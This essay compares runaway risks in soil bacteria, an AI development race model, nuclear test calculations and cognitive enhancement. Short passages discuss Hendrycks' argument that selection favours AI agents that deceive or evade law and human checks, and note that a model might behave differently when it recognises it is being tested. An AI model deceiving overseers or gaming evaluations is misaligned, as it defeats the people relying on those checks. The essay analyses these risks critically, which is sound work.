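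The researchers then picked the 20 or so of 119 soil bacteria that changed the pH most, and found that five of them died with little buffer and grew with more. Those five are about a quarter of the strains tested, but the tested strains were the most likely to show this effect. They are 4 per cent of all 119, though the researchers didn't test the other 100 or so.

In this experiment, a population destroys itself within a day, which is too little time for a trait to evolve and spread. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that the trait may have evolved earlier, because a cell that quickly burns sugar outgrows one that burns it more slowly and does less harm to the others. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* includes this competition in a model of tumour cells. Cells that use sugar quickly and inefficiently release lactic acid as they spread. In one simulation, once these cells made up about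 10 per cent of the population, the acid was killing cells faster than they could grow.

People often cite early cyanobacteria as the largest case. Their photosynthesis released oxygen, which built up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago and is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it. Rocks clearly record the rise in oxygen, but the evidence for a mass extinction is much weaker. Microbes of that age left few fossils that anyone can assign to a species, so the idea rests mainly on how oxygen affects such organisms today. Some geologists think the oxygen also caused a severe ice age by removing methane that had kept the planet warm, but the timing is disputed. The cyanobacteria survived, so any damage fell mostly on other organisms.

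### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a counterpart to the soil model in which every competitor is perfectly rational. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

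A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1.

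With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger in the first row because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose corner-cutting causes the disaster. As the number of teams grows very large, the equilibrium level of safety approaches zero. The soil mutant is in that position from the start because it is one of so many cells that withholding its enzyme barely affects its own food supply.

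Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger for a different reason. When *e* = 1 and everyone's capability is public, the leading team lowers its safety until the second team couldn't overtake it even by dropping all precautions. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With μ = 2, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five, so races with more teams tend to be closer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble on low safety, and the stronger ones have to allow for that.

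In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the situation in the first row of the table, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now publish their results on the same tests, which moves them closer to the situation in the last row.

Both results have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because a reckless winner is possible only if every team is weak. When enmity and μ are both low, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

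The percentages are no use as forecasts, because the model assumes that a disaster is possible, that precautions always slow a team down and that there is a single prize. If badly tested systems failed early and lost their makers customers, careful teams would have an advantage that the score leaves out. But the model does show that a disaster can be likely even when no team has made a mistake. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for itself given what the others are doing, so cleverer teams would make the same choices.

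### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies evolutionary theory to AI systems themselves. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. AI agents already differ in design and purpose, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers adopt some products much more than others.

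Hendrycks then argues that the kinds of AI that spread fastest will be selfish, meaning that they act in ways that increase their own numbers, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Over time the second company tends to win, and others copy its agent's design or lose business. An agent that only appears useful can spread in the same way as one that is useful.

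He also thinks human control will weaken as this goes on. Managers will check an agent's work closely at first, then stop after months without an error, because checking costs money. The process could be much faster than biological evolution, since software can go through many generations in one human generation.

One objection is that people decide which AI systems get copied. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes of each generation, and within a few decades they had foxes that sought out human company. Under Lewontin's conditions selection will happen, but its direction depends on what the breeder or customer rewards, so honesty will spread if customers drop agents that lie to them.

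Hendrycks replies that developers have less choice than they seem to. A company that insists on strict limits while its rivals relax theirs may not last long enough to influence anything, so it isn't enough for some developers to build safe systems. This argument has the same logic as the soil model, but it holds only if the harmful trait brings in more business, which only some traits will do. Customers can easily see that an agent has deleted their files, but they may never find out that it broke the law on their behalf, and some wouldn't mind if they did. The argument is therefore strongest for harm that customers can't detect or that falls on somebody else.

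His use of "selfish" also makes the conclusion look more general than it is. He counts an AI that takes over a person's job as often behaving selfishly, even without intent. In that broad sense, selfish systems are already spreading, but an agent that replaces a clerk and does exactly as it is told is very different from one that escapes human control. Concluding that competition will produce the second kind requires the further premise that deception and the pursuit of power also give an AI a competitive advantage.

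### What bacteria cannot do

Bacteria have some defences against cheats. Infection Control Today describes an experiment in which lineages of *Myxococcus xanthus* evolved alongside a cheating strain and came to suppress it. This benefited the evolved cells and also protected their cooperative ancestor, which made far more spores when mixed with both the cheat and the evolved cells than with the cheat alone. Ratzke and colleagues mention several *Burkholderia* species that sense how crowded they are and change their metabolism before their waste kills them, whereas mutants that have lost this sense die.

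These defences exist only because earlier cells met the danger and some survived. People, by contrast, can work out where a threshold lies before reaching it, and they can negotiate. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The limits covered competing manufacturers together, so none had to lose sales to rivals by acting first.

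In the racing model, an agreement on safety could raise every team's expected payoff. With five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 and no information about capability, each team's expected payoff at equilibrium is 0.08, because each has a one-in-five chance of winning and the winner's AI has a 40 per cent chance of working. If all five agreed to full safety, each could expect 0.2. In this example, halving the hostility between teams, *e*, would lower the risk of disaster from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, and merging the five teams into two would remove it.

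But a promise alone would not hold. If four teams kept to full safety and the fifth secretly lowered its own level to 0.7, the fifth would win 35 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to about 0.245. Like the soil mutant, it would gain from precautions that the others take. The temptation would remain even if all five teams understood this arithmetic. Calls to slow AI development face the same difficulty whenever they depend on rivals keeping their word.

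An agreement therefore needs some way for the teams to check on one another, but in most versions of the model, a disaster is more likely when the teams know more about one another. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy, which often reduces the danger in their model, can also undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is taking precautions will probably also learn how far ahead it is. If the agreement later fails, the teams will go back to racing with more knowledge of one another than they had before.

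## Nuclear calculations made before the first tests

In the racing model, every team knows exactly how likely its own AI is to cause a disaster. In reality, people who build something new have to work out the risk, and the physicists who developed nuclear reactors and bombs tried to do so in advance. They succeeded with the first reactor and correctly predicted that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they badly misjudged an early hydrogen bomb.

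### Chicago Pile-1

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. Over *n* generations, the number of fissions per generation multiplies by *k*^*n*, so the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum, it had 57 layers and about 350 tonnes of graphite, with lumps of uranium spaced through it. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Strips of cadmium limited the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

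According to EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction*, the team had already built about thirty smaller piles. A small pile loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain a reaction. But if a neutron source sits at one end, the rate at which the neutron count falls with distance shows what *k* would be in an infinitely large pile of the same material. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives a *k* of 1.07 for the best material and 1.04 and 1.03 for the rest. In the finished pile, which still leaked neutrons, *k* was only about 1.0006.

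The team's estimates from the small piles were slightly wrong, and in the dangerous direction. The real pile reached its critical size, where *k* equals 1, at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Smyth infers that the earlier values of *k* had been too low. If the team had trusted them and built the whole planned sphere, the pile would have gone well past its critical size, with only the cadmium to restrain the reaction.

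Fermi's team avoided this by measuring as it built. Every night it left indium foil near the centre, and every morning it measured *A*, the radioactivity neutrons had produced in the foil. If the material's *k* were exactly 1, *A* would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's radius *R*, and *R*²/*A* would stay constant. In better material, *A* grows faster and approaches infinity at the critical size, so *R*²/*A* falls to zero. If *R*²/*A* fell from 60 at layer 40 to 30 at layer 50, for example, a straight line through those points would reach zero at layer 60. The team could therefore predict the critical layer before laying it and correct the prediction each day.

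A small minority of late neutrons made the pile controllable once *k* passed 1. More than 99 per cent of neutrons emerge at the moment of fission, and in a graphite pile they take about a thousandth of a second to cause another fission. The other 0.65 per cent or so come from the fragments of split nuclei, after an average delay of about 13 seconds.

If *k* were 1.0006 and every neutron were prompt, a thousand generations would pass each second and the reaction would grow by a factor of 1.0006^1000, or about 1.8, every second. After a minute it would be some 4,000 trillion times as intense. But the prompt neutrons alone multiply by only 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, each generation, which is less than 1, so the reaction can grow only as the delayed neutrons arrive. The average time between generations rises to about 0.085 seconds (0.001 + 0.0065 × 13), and the reaction takes roughly a minute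 and a half to double. Smyth adds that when a rod was only 1 centimetre beyond the critical position, doubling took about four hours.

At *k* = 1.01 this protection would be gone. The prompt neutrons alone would multiply by 1.0034, and the reaction would grow about thirtyfold every second. An increase of less than 1 per cent in *k* can therefore turn a reaction that someone can control by hand into one that nobody could. Physicists had discovered the late neutrons in 1939, so Fermi knew about them in time.

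On 2 December 1942, the physicist George Weil pulled the last control rod out of the pile in steps while Fermi checked the neutron count against his calculations. University of Chicago Magazine relates that an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile that morning because the team had set its trigger too low, and everyone broke for lunch. In the afternoon the pile ran at half a watt. Nobody had a full theory of the forces inside a nucleus, but the team could run the pile without one because it could measure *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, and knew that fission releases some neutrons after a delay.

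### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Fermi could bring his reactor to the critical size one layer at a time, but nobody could set off a bomb gradually. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated the chance as very low, although nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

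The best-known version of the argument is in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity, so it is poor evidence of how well anyone understood the danger when they took the risk. In October 1945, Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe in this respect. He told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists' conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts, but he had a reason to play up the contrast.

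LA-602 compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation removes it. Radiation removes energy because fast electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape through the surrounding air. If radiation removes energy faster than fusion supplies it at every temperature, the burning can't spread. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor.

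They didn't know how much energy fusion would release, so they deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought any common outcome could supply. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares this energy gain with the energy lost. At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times the gains. The two are closest at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses are still 1.6 times the gains. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees.

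A second argument, which did not depend on the fusion rate, was that a small ball of hot air would lose most of its fusion energy to its surroundings, because the particles that carry most of that energy travel about 57 metres through air. By a rough calculation, heating the nuclei in a ball of 57-metre radius to 10 MeV takes as much energy as 23,000 megatons of TNT, more than a million times the energy of Trinity. Only about 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this heating, so the LessWrong post estimates that Trinity fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

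Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded that the air might still burn in some less simple way. They thought even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. Its physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. According to the LessWrong post, the true likelihood of fusion is at most half the assumed value, which would raise the smallest safety factor to at least 3.2.

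Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 also omitted the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere this way. The reaction releases far too little energy to spread, so the report's conclusion still held, but the physicists could not have relied on every omission being harmless.

Arguments of this kind are hard to turn into probabilities. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, reportedly said that he had approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan traces the figure to a 1959 interview. Other accounts give three in a million, which is nine times as high. LA-602 contains no such probability, and the LessWrong post suggests treating Compton's story as apocryphal.

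Either figure would also leave out the chance that the calculation was wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about risk estimates in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, about thirty times the one in three million that Compton supposedly calculated. The second argument in LA-602 is therefore valuable, because a mistake about how readily nitrogen fuses would not have given Trinity a million times more energy.

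### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, Los Alamos detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the designers' prediction at 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at 5 to 6. The bomb released 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

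The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which a neutron can split into helium and tritium, and tritium fuses readily with deuterium. A fast enough neutron can also split the rest, lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause another reaction, but the designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert. On this account, the extra tritium more than doubled the yield.

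Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Modern simulations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion. A colleague at Livermore, the other laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, got similar results with separate software.

Bates and Chadwick agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. The estimate of how readily fast neutrons make tritium from it rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954, but correcting that number does not explain the gap between the predicted and actual yields. They suspect that the designers had poor data on how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, though they doubt that anyone will ever be sure of the cause. Outsiders can't easily check simulations of a bomb, but agreement between two laboratories is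 better evidence than a story that historians and weapons scientists had repeated for decades.

Bravo is no longer a clear example of an omitted reaction, but it may be a more worrying case. Its designers had equations, measurements and the results of a full-scale hydrogen explosion in 1952, yet their prediction of its yield was too low by a factor of between two and three, and their successors cannot explain the error seventy years later.

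An error of that size in the fusion rate would have exceeded LA-602's smallest safety factor of 1.6. The conclusion about the atmosphere was still much more secure than the Bravo prediction, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had chosen values for the uncertain quantities that made ignition more likely, and they had a huge second margin. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate yield estimate possible, so their errors could make it too high or too low.

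A bounding argument can therefore succeed where a forecast fails, and it needs less theory, but it applies only to the outcome and causes it covers. LA-602 was right about atmospheric ignition, but it did not cover the fallout that harmed islanders downwind of the Bravo test.

### The comparison with AI

The atmosphere scare now comes up in debates about AI. In a comment on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier", Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Manhattan Project scientists had feared igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. He worried that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks. The LessWrong post replies that the physicists had already ruled the danger out. It is right about the physics, but it relies on a report written after the test, and Teller's letter suggests the case against ignition was weaker in 1945. Zhao's worry about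 rivalry doesn't depend on that history.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has cited LA-602 as a model of honest risk analysis. *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, a summary of his essay, contrasts LA-602 with a later review of whether a particle collider could destroy the world, and dismisses that review as public relations. LA-602 is frank about its own weak points. But the report was secret and came after Trinity, the first test, so its frankness could not alarm the public or stop that test. A company that has to justify training a new AI system before starting has much more to lose by admitting doubt.

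A larger difficulty is that AI developers have nothing like *k*. Fermi could measure *k*, and its threshold was exactly 1 by definition. He also had equations to predict the behavior of large piles from small ones, which could not run away. There is no agreed single measure of intelligence, and nobody knows of a value at which an AI system becomes able to escape control. AI research that speeds up further AI research may have a growth threshold, but it would be much harder to measure than *k*.

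AI developers also run small trials. Before training a large language model, they often train a series of smaller ones and measure each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As the amount of computation *C* increases, the loss tends to follow the curve *c* + *a* × *C*^−*b*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that developers fit to the results. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11 per cent of the loss above *c*. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, which is arguably a better forecast than Fermi got from his small piles.

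But the loss does not measure danger, and no value of it marks a threshold as *k* = 1 does. Particular abilities can also depart from the trend. The same report describes a reasoning test on which earlier models did worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well. Fermi knew why *R*²/*A* had to reach zero, but a developer who extrapolates a test score usually knows only the trend.

Developers can also copy Fermi's daily measurements by testing a model repeatedly during training and stopping if a dangerous ability appears. This works if the ability develops gradually enough for the tests to catch it, and if the model performs as well as it can on them. Unlike uranium, a model might behave differently when it is being measured if it can recognise the test. Small models are also less useful here than small piles were, since a small model may be safe to test only because it lacks the abilities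 that would make a larger one dangerous.

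## Attempts to raise human and animal intelligence

Biologists have made flies, fish and mice better at learning and then measured what else changed. In most of these experiments another trait got worse, though never by enough to endanger a population. These losses may explain why evolution had not already made the animals smarter, which is relevant to whether people could safely raise their own intelligence.

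### Flies, fish and mice

In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki studied fruit flies they had bred for learning. In each generation they offered the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one made bitter with quinine. Later they offered both flavours without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered the bad taste left more descendants. In the populations that became better at learning, the larvae consistently became worse at competing for food.

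Burger, Kolß and colleagues found in *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) that flies bred to learn better had lifespans about 15 per cent shorter than those of ordinary flies. They also found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, though this difference disappeared with age. Since the link appeared in two unrelated sets of populations, it is unlikely to come from chance differences among the founding flies.

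Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred one group of guppies from the fifth of pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and another from the fifth with the smallest. After two generations, the two groups' brains differed in size by 9 per cent. Large-brained females did better at a task that involved telling numbers apart, but had about 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. Large-brained fish, especially males, also had smaller guts.

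Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, doubted that the larger brains explained the better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the claim in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Later results are mixed. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) reported that large-brained males learned a maze faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a test of 96 females from lines whose brains differed by about 15 per cent. Brain size did not predict how they went about relearning a task.

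Larger brains helped female guppies avoid being eaten. For *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put 800 guppies and one pike cichlid, a predator of guppies, into each of six artificial streams. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2 per cent of the large-brained females were alive, against 43.6 per cent of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38.3 and 40.0 per cent, which is no real difference. Large-brained males are more colourful, so predators may see them more easily. The females' advantage may come from caution. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (2015), van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues found that large-brained females spent less time approaching a model predator to inspect it.

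The gain in survival and the loss in fertility are of similar size. A female with a 15 per cent better chance of survival and 19 per cent fewer young would leave about 7 per cent fewer young overall (1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93). This estimate is crude, because the two figures come from different experiments and a longer life can bring more broods, but it suggests how selection might keep brain size roughly stable, favouring larger brains only where predators are common. It is unclear whether this happens in the wild. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, called the evidence on how predation affects brain evolution inconclusive.

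In 1999 the neurobiologist Joe Tsien and his colleagues changed a single gene in mice so that their forebrains produced more NR2B, one part of the NMDA receptor. This receptor, a protein on nerve cells, responds only when two signals arrive together, which helps the brain link events that coincide. According to Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice*, the altered mice remembered objects for longer than normal mice did and performed better on several other tests of learning.

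Two years later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) reported in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* that such mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to injury and inflammation. The extra NR2B was present in two forebrain areas that process pain. After an injection of formalin, an irritant, the altered mice spent more time licking the spot, and *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* notes a similar increase in a second line of these mice. Memory tests alone would not have revealed this stronger reaction, which might mean that the mice felt more pain or only that they learned more from it.

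Some experiments find almost no cost to faster learning. In *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary wasps. Their learning drifted back towards normal once the breeders stopped selecting for it, which hints at a small cost that the other measurements missed. The wasps also lived in a laboratory, where conditions were easier than in the wild. *The quick are the dead* reports that, among wild pheasants, the birds slowest to unlearn an association survived longest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that doing well on a learning test need not be an advantage in the wild.

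These experiments show that a greater ability to learn has drawbacks for an animal even if it never uses that ability. They do not show that intelligence is self-destructive, because a fly that dies early from the physical demands of its nervous system has not harmed itself by anything it learned. The experiments also changed learning by modest amounts, in animals that cannot build anything dangerous.

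### Why evolution stopped where it did

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask why evolution hasn't already made a given change to the human body or mind if it would be an improvement. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They think an enhancement deserves suspicion until someone can answer it, and they describe three kinds of answer.

The trade-offs that limited the human brain have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. That was a heavy burden when food was scarce, and a baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased both limits, so a slightly larger or more active brain might now be an overall advantage. But plentiful food may not remove the whole burden, because the large-brained female guppies had fewer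 young even though the researchers fed them regularly.

Another answer is that people want different things from what evolution favours. Many people who use contraception consider it an improvement, though it reduces their number of descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Greater compassion might have harmed our ancestors by leading them to spare enemies who later came back to fight, but a society today might want it because it leads people to spare their enemies.

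Evolution is also limited in ways that a surgeon or a genetic engineer is not. Losing the appendix would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so shrinking it gradually would have raised the risk of infection before eliminating it. A useful mutation may also not have had time to spread. One that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. The ability to digest milk in adulthood is only 5,000 to 10,000 years old and has not reached everyone, which is why lactase pills are useful.

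Sometimes nobody can answer the challenge. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that changing a complex evolved system without knowing why it is the way it is carries a considerable risk, a warning they repeat with van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). But they accept that long experience with a treatment, or good results in a similar animal, can justify going ahead carefully without an explanation. So even a method designed to respect nature's complexity requires much less than a full mechanistic understanding.

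The challenge's weakness is that plausible evolutionary stories are easy to invent and hard to check. Someone who wanted to give people extra NR2B could have argued in 2000 that evolution kept NR2B levels low to save energy, and that we now have plenty of food. That story would have met the challenge without accounting for the pain. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that an intervention can meet the challenge and still have unforeseen side effects, and they also want clinical trials.

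The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig are more pessimistic about finding easy improvements. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), they argue that many mental abilities work best at a moderate level. Stimulants such as Ritalin often help people with poor attention but can make people with good attention perform worse. Other gains weaken a different ability. Forgetting can be useful, for example, because a person who remembers every detail may struggle to see what the details have in common. If Hills and Hertwig are right, a better score on one test is weak evidence that a drug has raised overall intelligence.

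However, we cannot infer whether a cleverer species would destroy itself from the evolutionary limits on human brain size, or from finding a way around them. Selection responded to hunger, childbirth and predators because they killed people generation after generation. It could not respond to nuclear war, which has never happened on a scale that would affect our genes.

### Whether people must become better before they become cleverer

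The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) that cognitive enhancement could make a catastrophe more likely. They start from the claim that destroying is easier than protecting. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people, but hardly anyone will ever have the chance to save as many. Science makes each person more powerful, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Eventually a great many people would be able to cause a catastrophe, and any one of them who wanted to could do it.

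Under simple assumptions, the risk that someone uses a catastrophic weapon rises as more people gain access to one, even if people become no more wicked. Suppose that each person with access has a one in a million chance of using it in a given year. The yearly risk is 0.1 per cent if a thousand people have access and 63 per cent if a million do (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000).

Persson and Savulescu conclude that it is urgent to develop moral enhancement, which means raising people's altruism and sense of justice, by drugs or genetic changes if education isn't enough. Until it arrives, they would prefer slower scientific progress. In the example, though, making half of the million people harmless lowers the yearly risk only from 63 to 39 per cent. Bringing it back to 0.1 per cent would require a thousandfold improvement across the whole group. The people most likely to misuse a weapon are also the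 least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu saw this problem and suggested making safe moral enhancement compulsory.

Elizabeth Fenton replied in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) that this leaves humanity stuck, because nobody knows how to make people reliably kinder, and finding out would take the sort of scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu want to hold back. She thinks they exaggerate the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalue its benefits, which could include protection from the dangers they fear. Her point that the research has to come first is strong, but it doesn't show that the protection would arrive before the weapons. Smallpox was eradicated almost two centuries after the first vaccine against it, while an attack with the virus would need only a few weeks to spread.

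John Harris objected on different grounds in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He argues that a person who cannot choose to do wrong is not acting well, so altering people's feelings to rule out bad behaviour would destroy the freedom that makes virtue worth having. He also thinks that much wrongdoing comes from false beliefs and bad reasoning. Racists usually believe untrue things about other races, which clearer thinking would help to correct. Persson and Savulescu answered that a kinder disposition need not remove anyone's freedom, since women are on average less violent than men and nobody thinks they are less free.

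A person can plan a massacre competently without any false belief about how weapons work, though Harris is surely right that some harm comes from error. In Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?*, the philosopher Mark Walker raises a worry similar to Persson and Savulescu's when he imagines people who are brilliant at physics but lack the virtues to use it well. Both sides mostly leave out rivalry. The people who run nuclear arsenals need not be unusually cruel or stupid, and a general increase in sympathy might not change what rival governments think they have to do.

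### Choosing embryos

Some parents can already try to have more intelligent children. A couple using IVF usually has several embryos, and a company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was telling customers they could gain more than six IQ points by choosing the best of ten embryos. In 2025 two other companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began openly offering predictions of intelligence.

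The expected gain depends on how much siblings differ, how well the score predicts those differences, and how many embryos there are to choose from. Siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, compared with 15 for the population as a whole. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and IQ among siblings is *r*, the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos is about 1.54 × 10.6 × *r*. An *r* of 0.2 gives 3.3 points, and a gain of six points would need an *r* of about 0.37. At *r* = 0.2, doubling the number of embryos to twenty raises the gain only to 4 points. Some embryos fail to implant, so parents often cannot have the one they chose.

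*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from embryo selection with the polygenic scores then available. It also found that in real families with many adult children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest. Scores have improved since then. A 2025 validation study by Herasight supports larger gains, but the company's own researchers carried it out. Children born from selected embryos are still very young, so every estimate, including the sceptical ones, is a prediction.

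A genetic variant that raises test scores may have other effects too, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of an APOE variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect early mental development. Turley and colleagues (2021) warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that parents who choose the embryo with the best genetic score for years of schooling would also be choosing a somewhat higher risk of bipolar disorder. But many side effects seem beneficial. Variants linked to higher intelligence are also linked, on average, to longer life and less attention deficit disorder, though to slightly more autism. This suggests that not every gain in intelligence brings an equal harm.

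A polygenic score is almost entirely trend knowledge. It shows which genetic variants go with higher test results, but almost nobody knows what most of them do in the brain. Selection is still fairly safe, because each embryo is a child the couple might have had anyway, with variants that people have carried for thousands of years. There would be less reason to think it safe if selection went much further. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo from ten could add at most about 11.5 IQ points, even if scientists knew every relevant genetic effect. Repeating the selection over ten generations of cells in a laboratory might add as many as 130. Nobody has ever had such a genome, so experience with ordinary people would be a poor guide to its effects.

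### Smarter people before smarter machines

Some people who fear superhuman AI see human enhancement as an alternative. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to work on such AI and favour using the time to make people more intelligent. They think the first attempt to control a machine much cleverer than its makers has to succeed, and that today's researchers too readily believe in plans that will not work. People much more intelligent than anyone today might be better at noticing when they do not understand something. They would also start with human brains and upbringings, so their values would be more familiar than a machine's.

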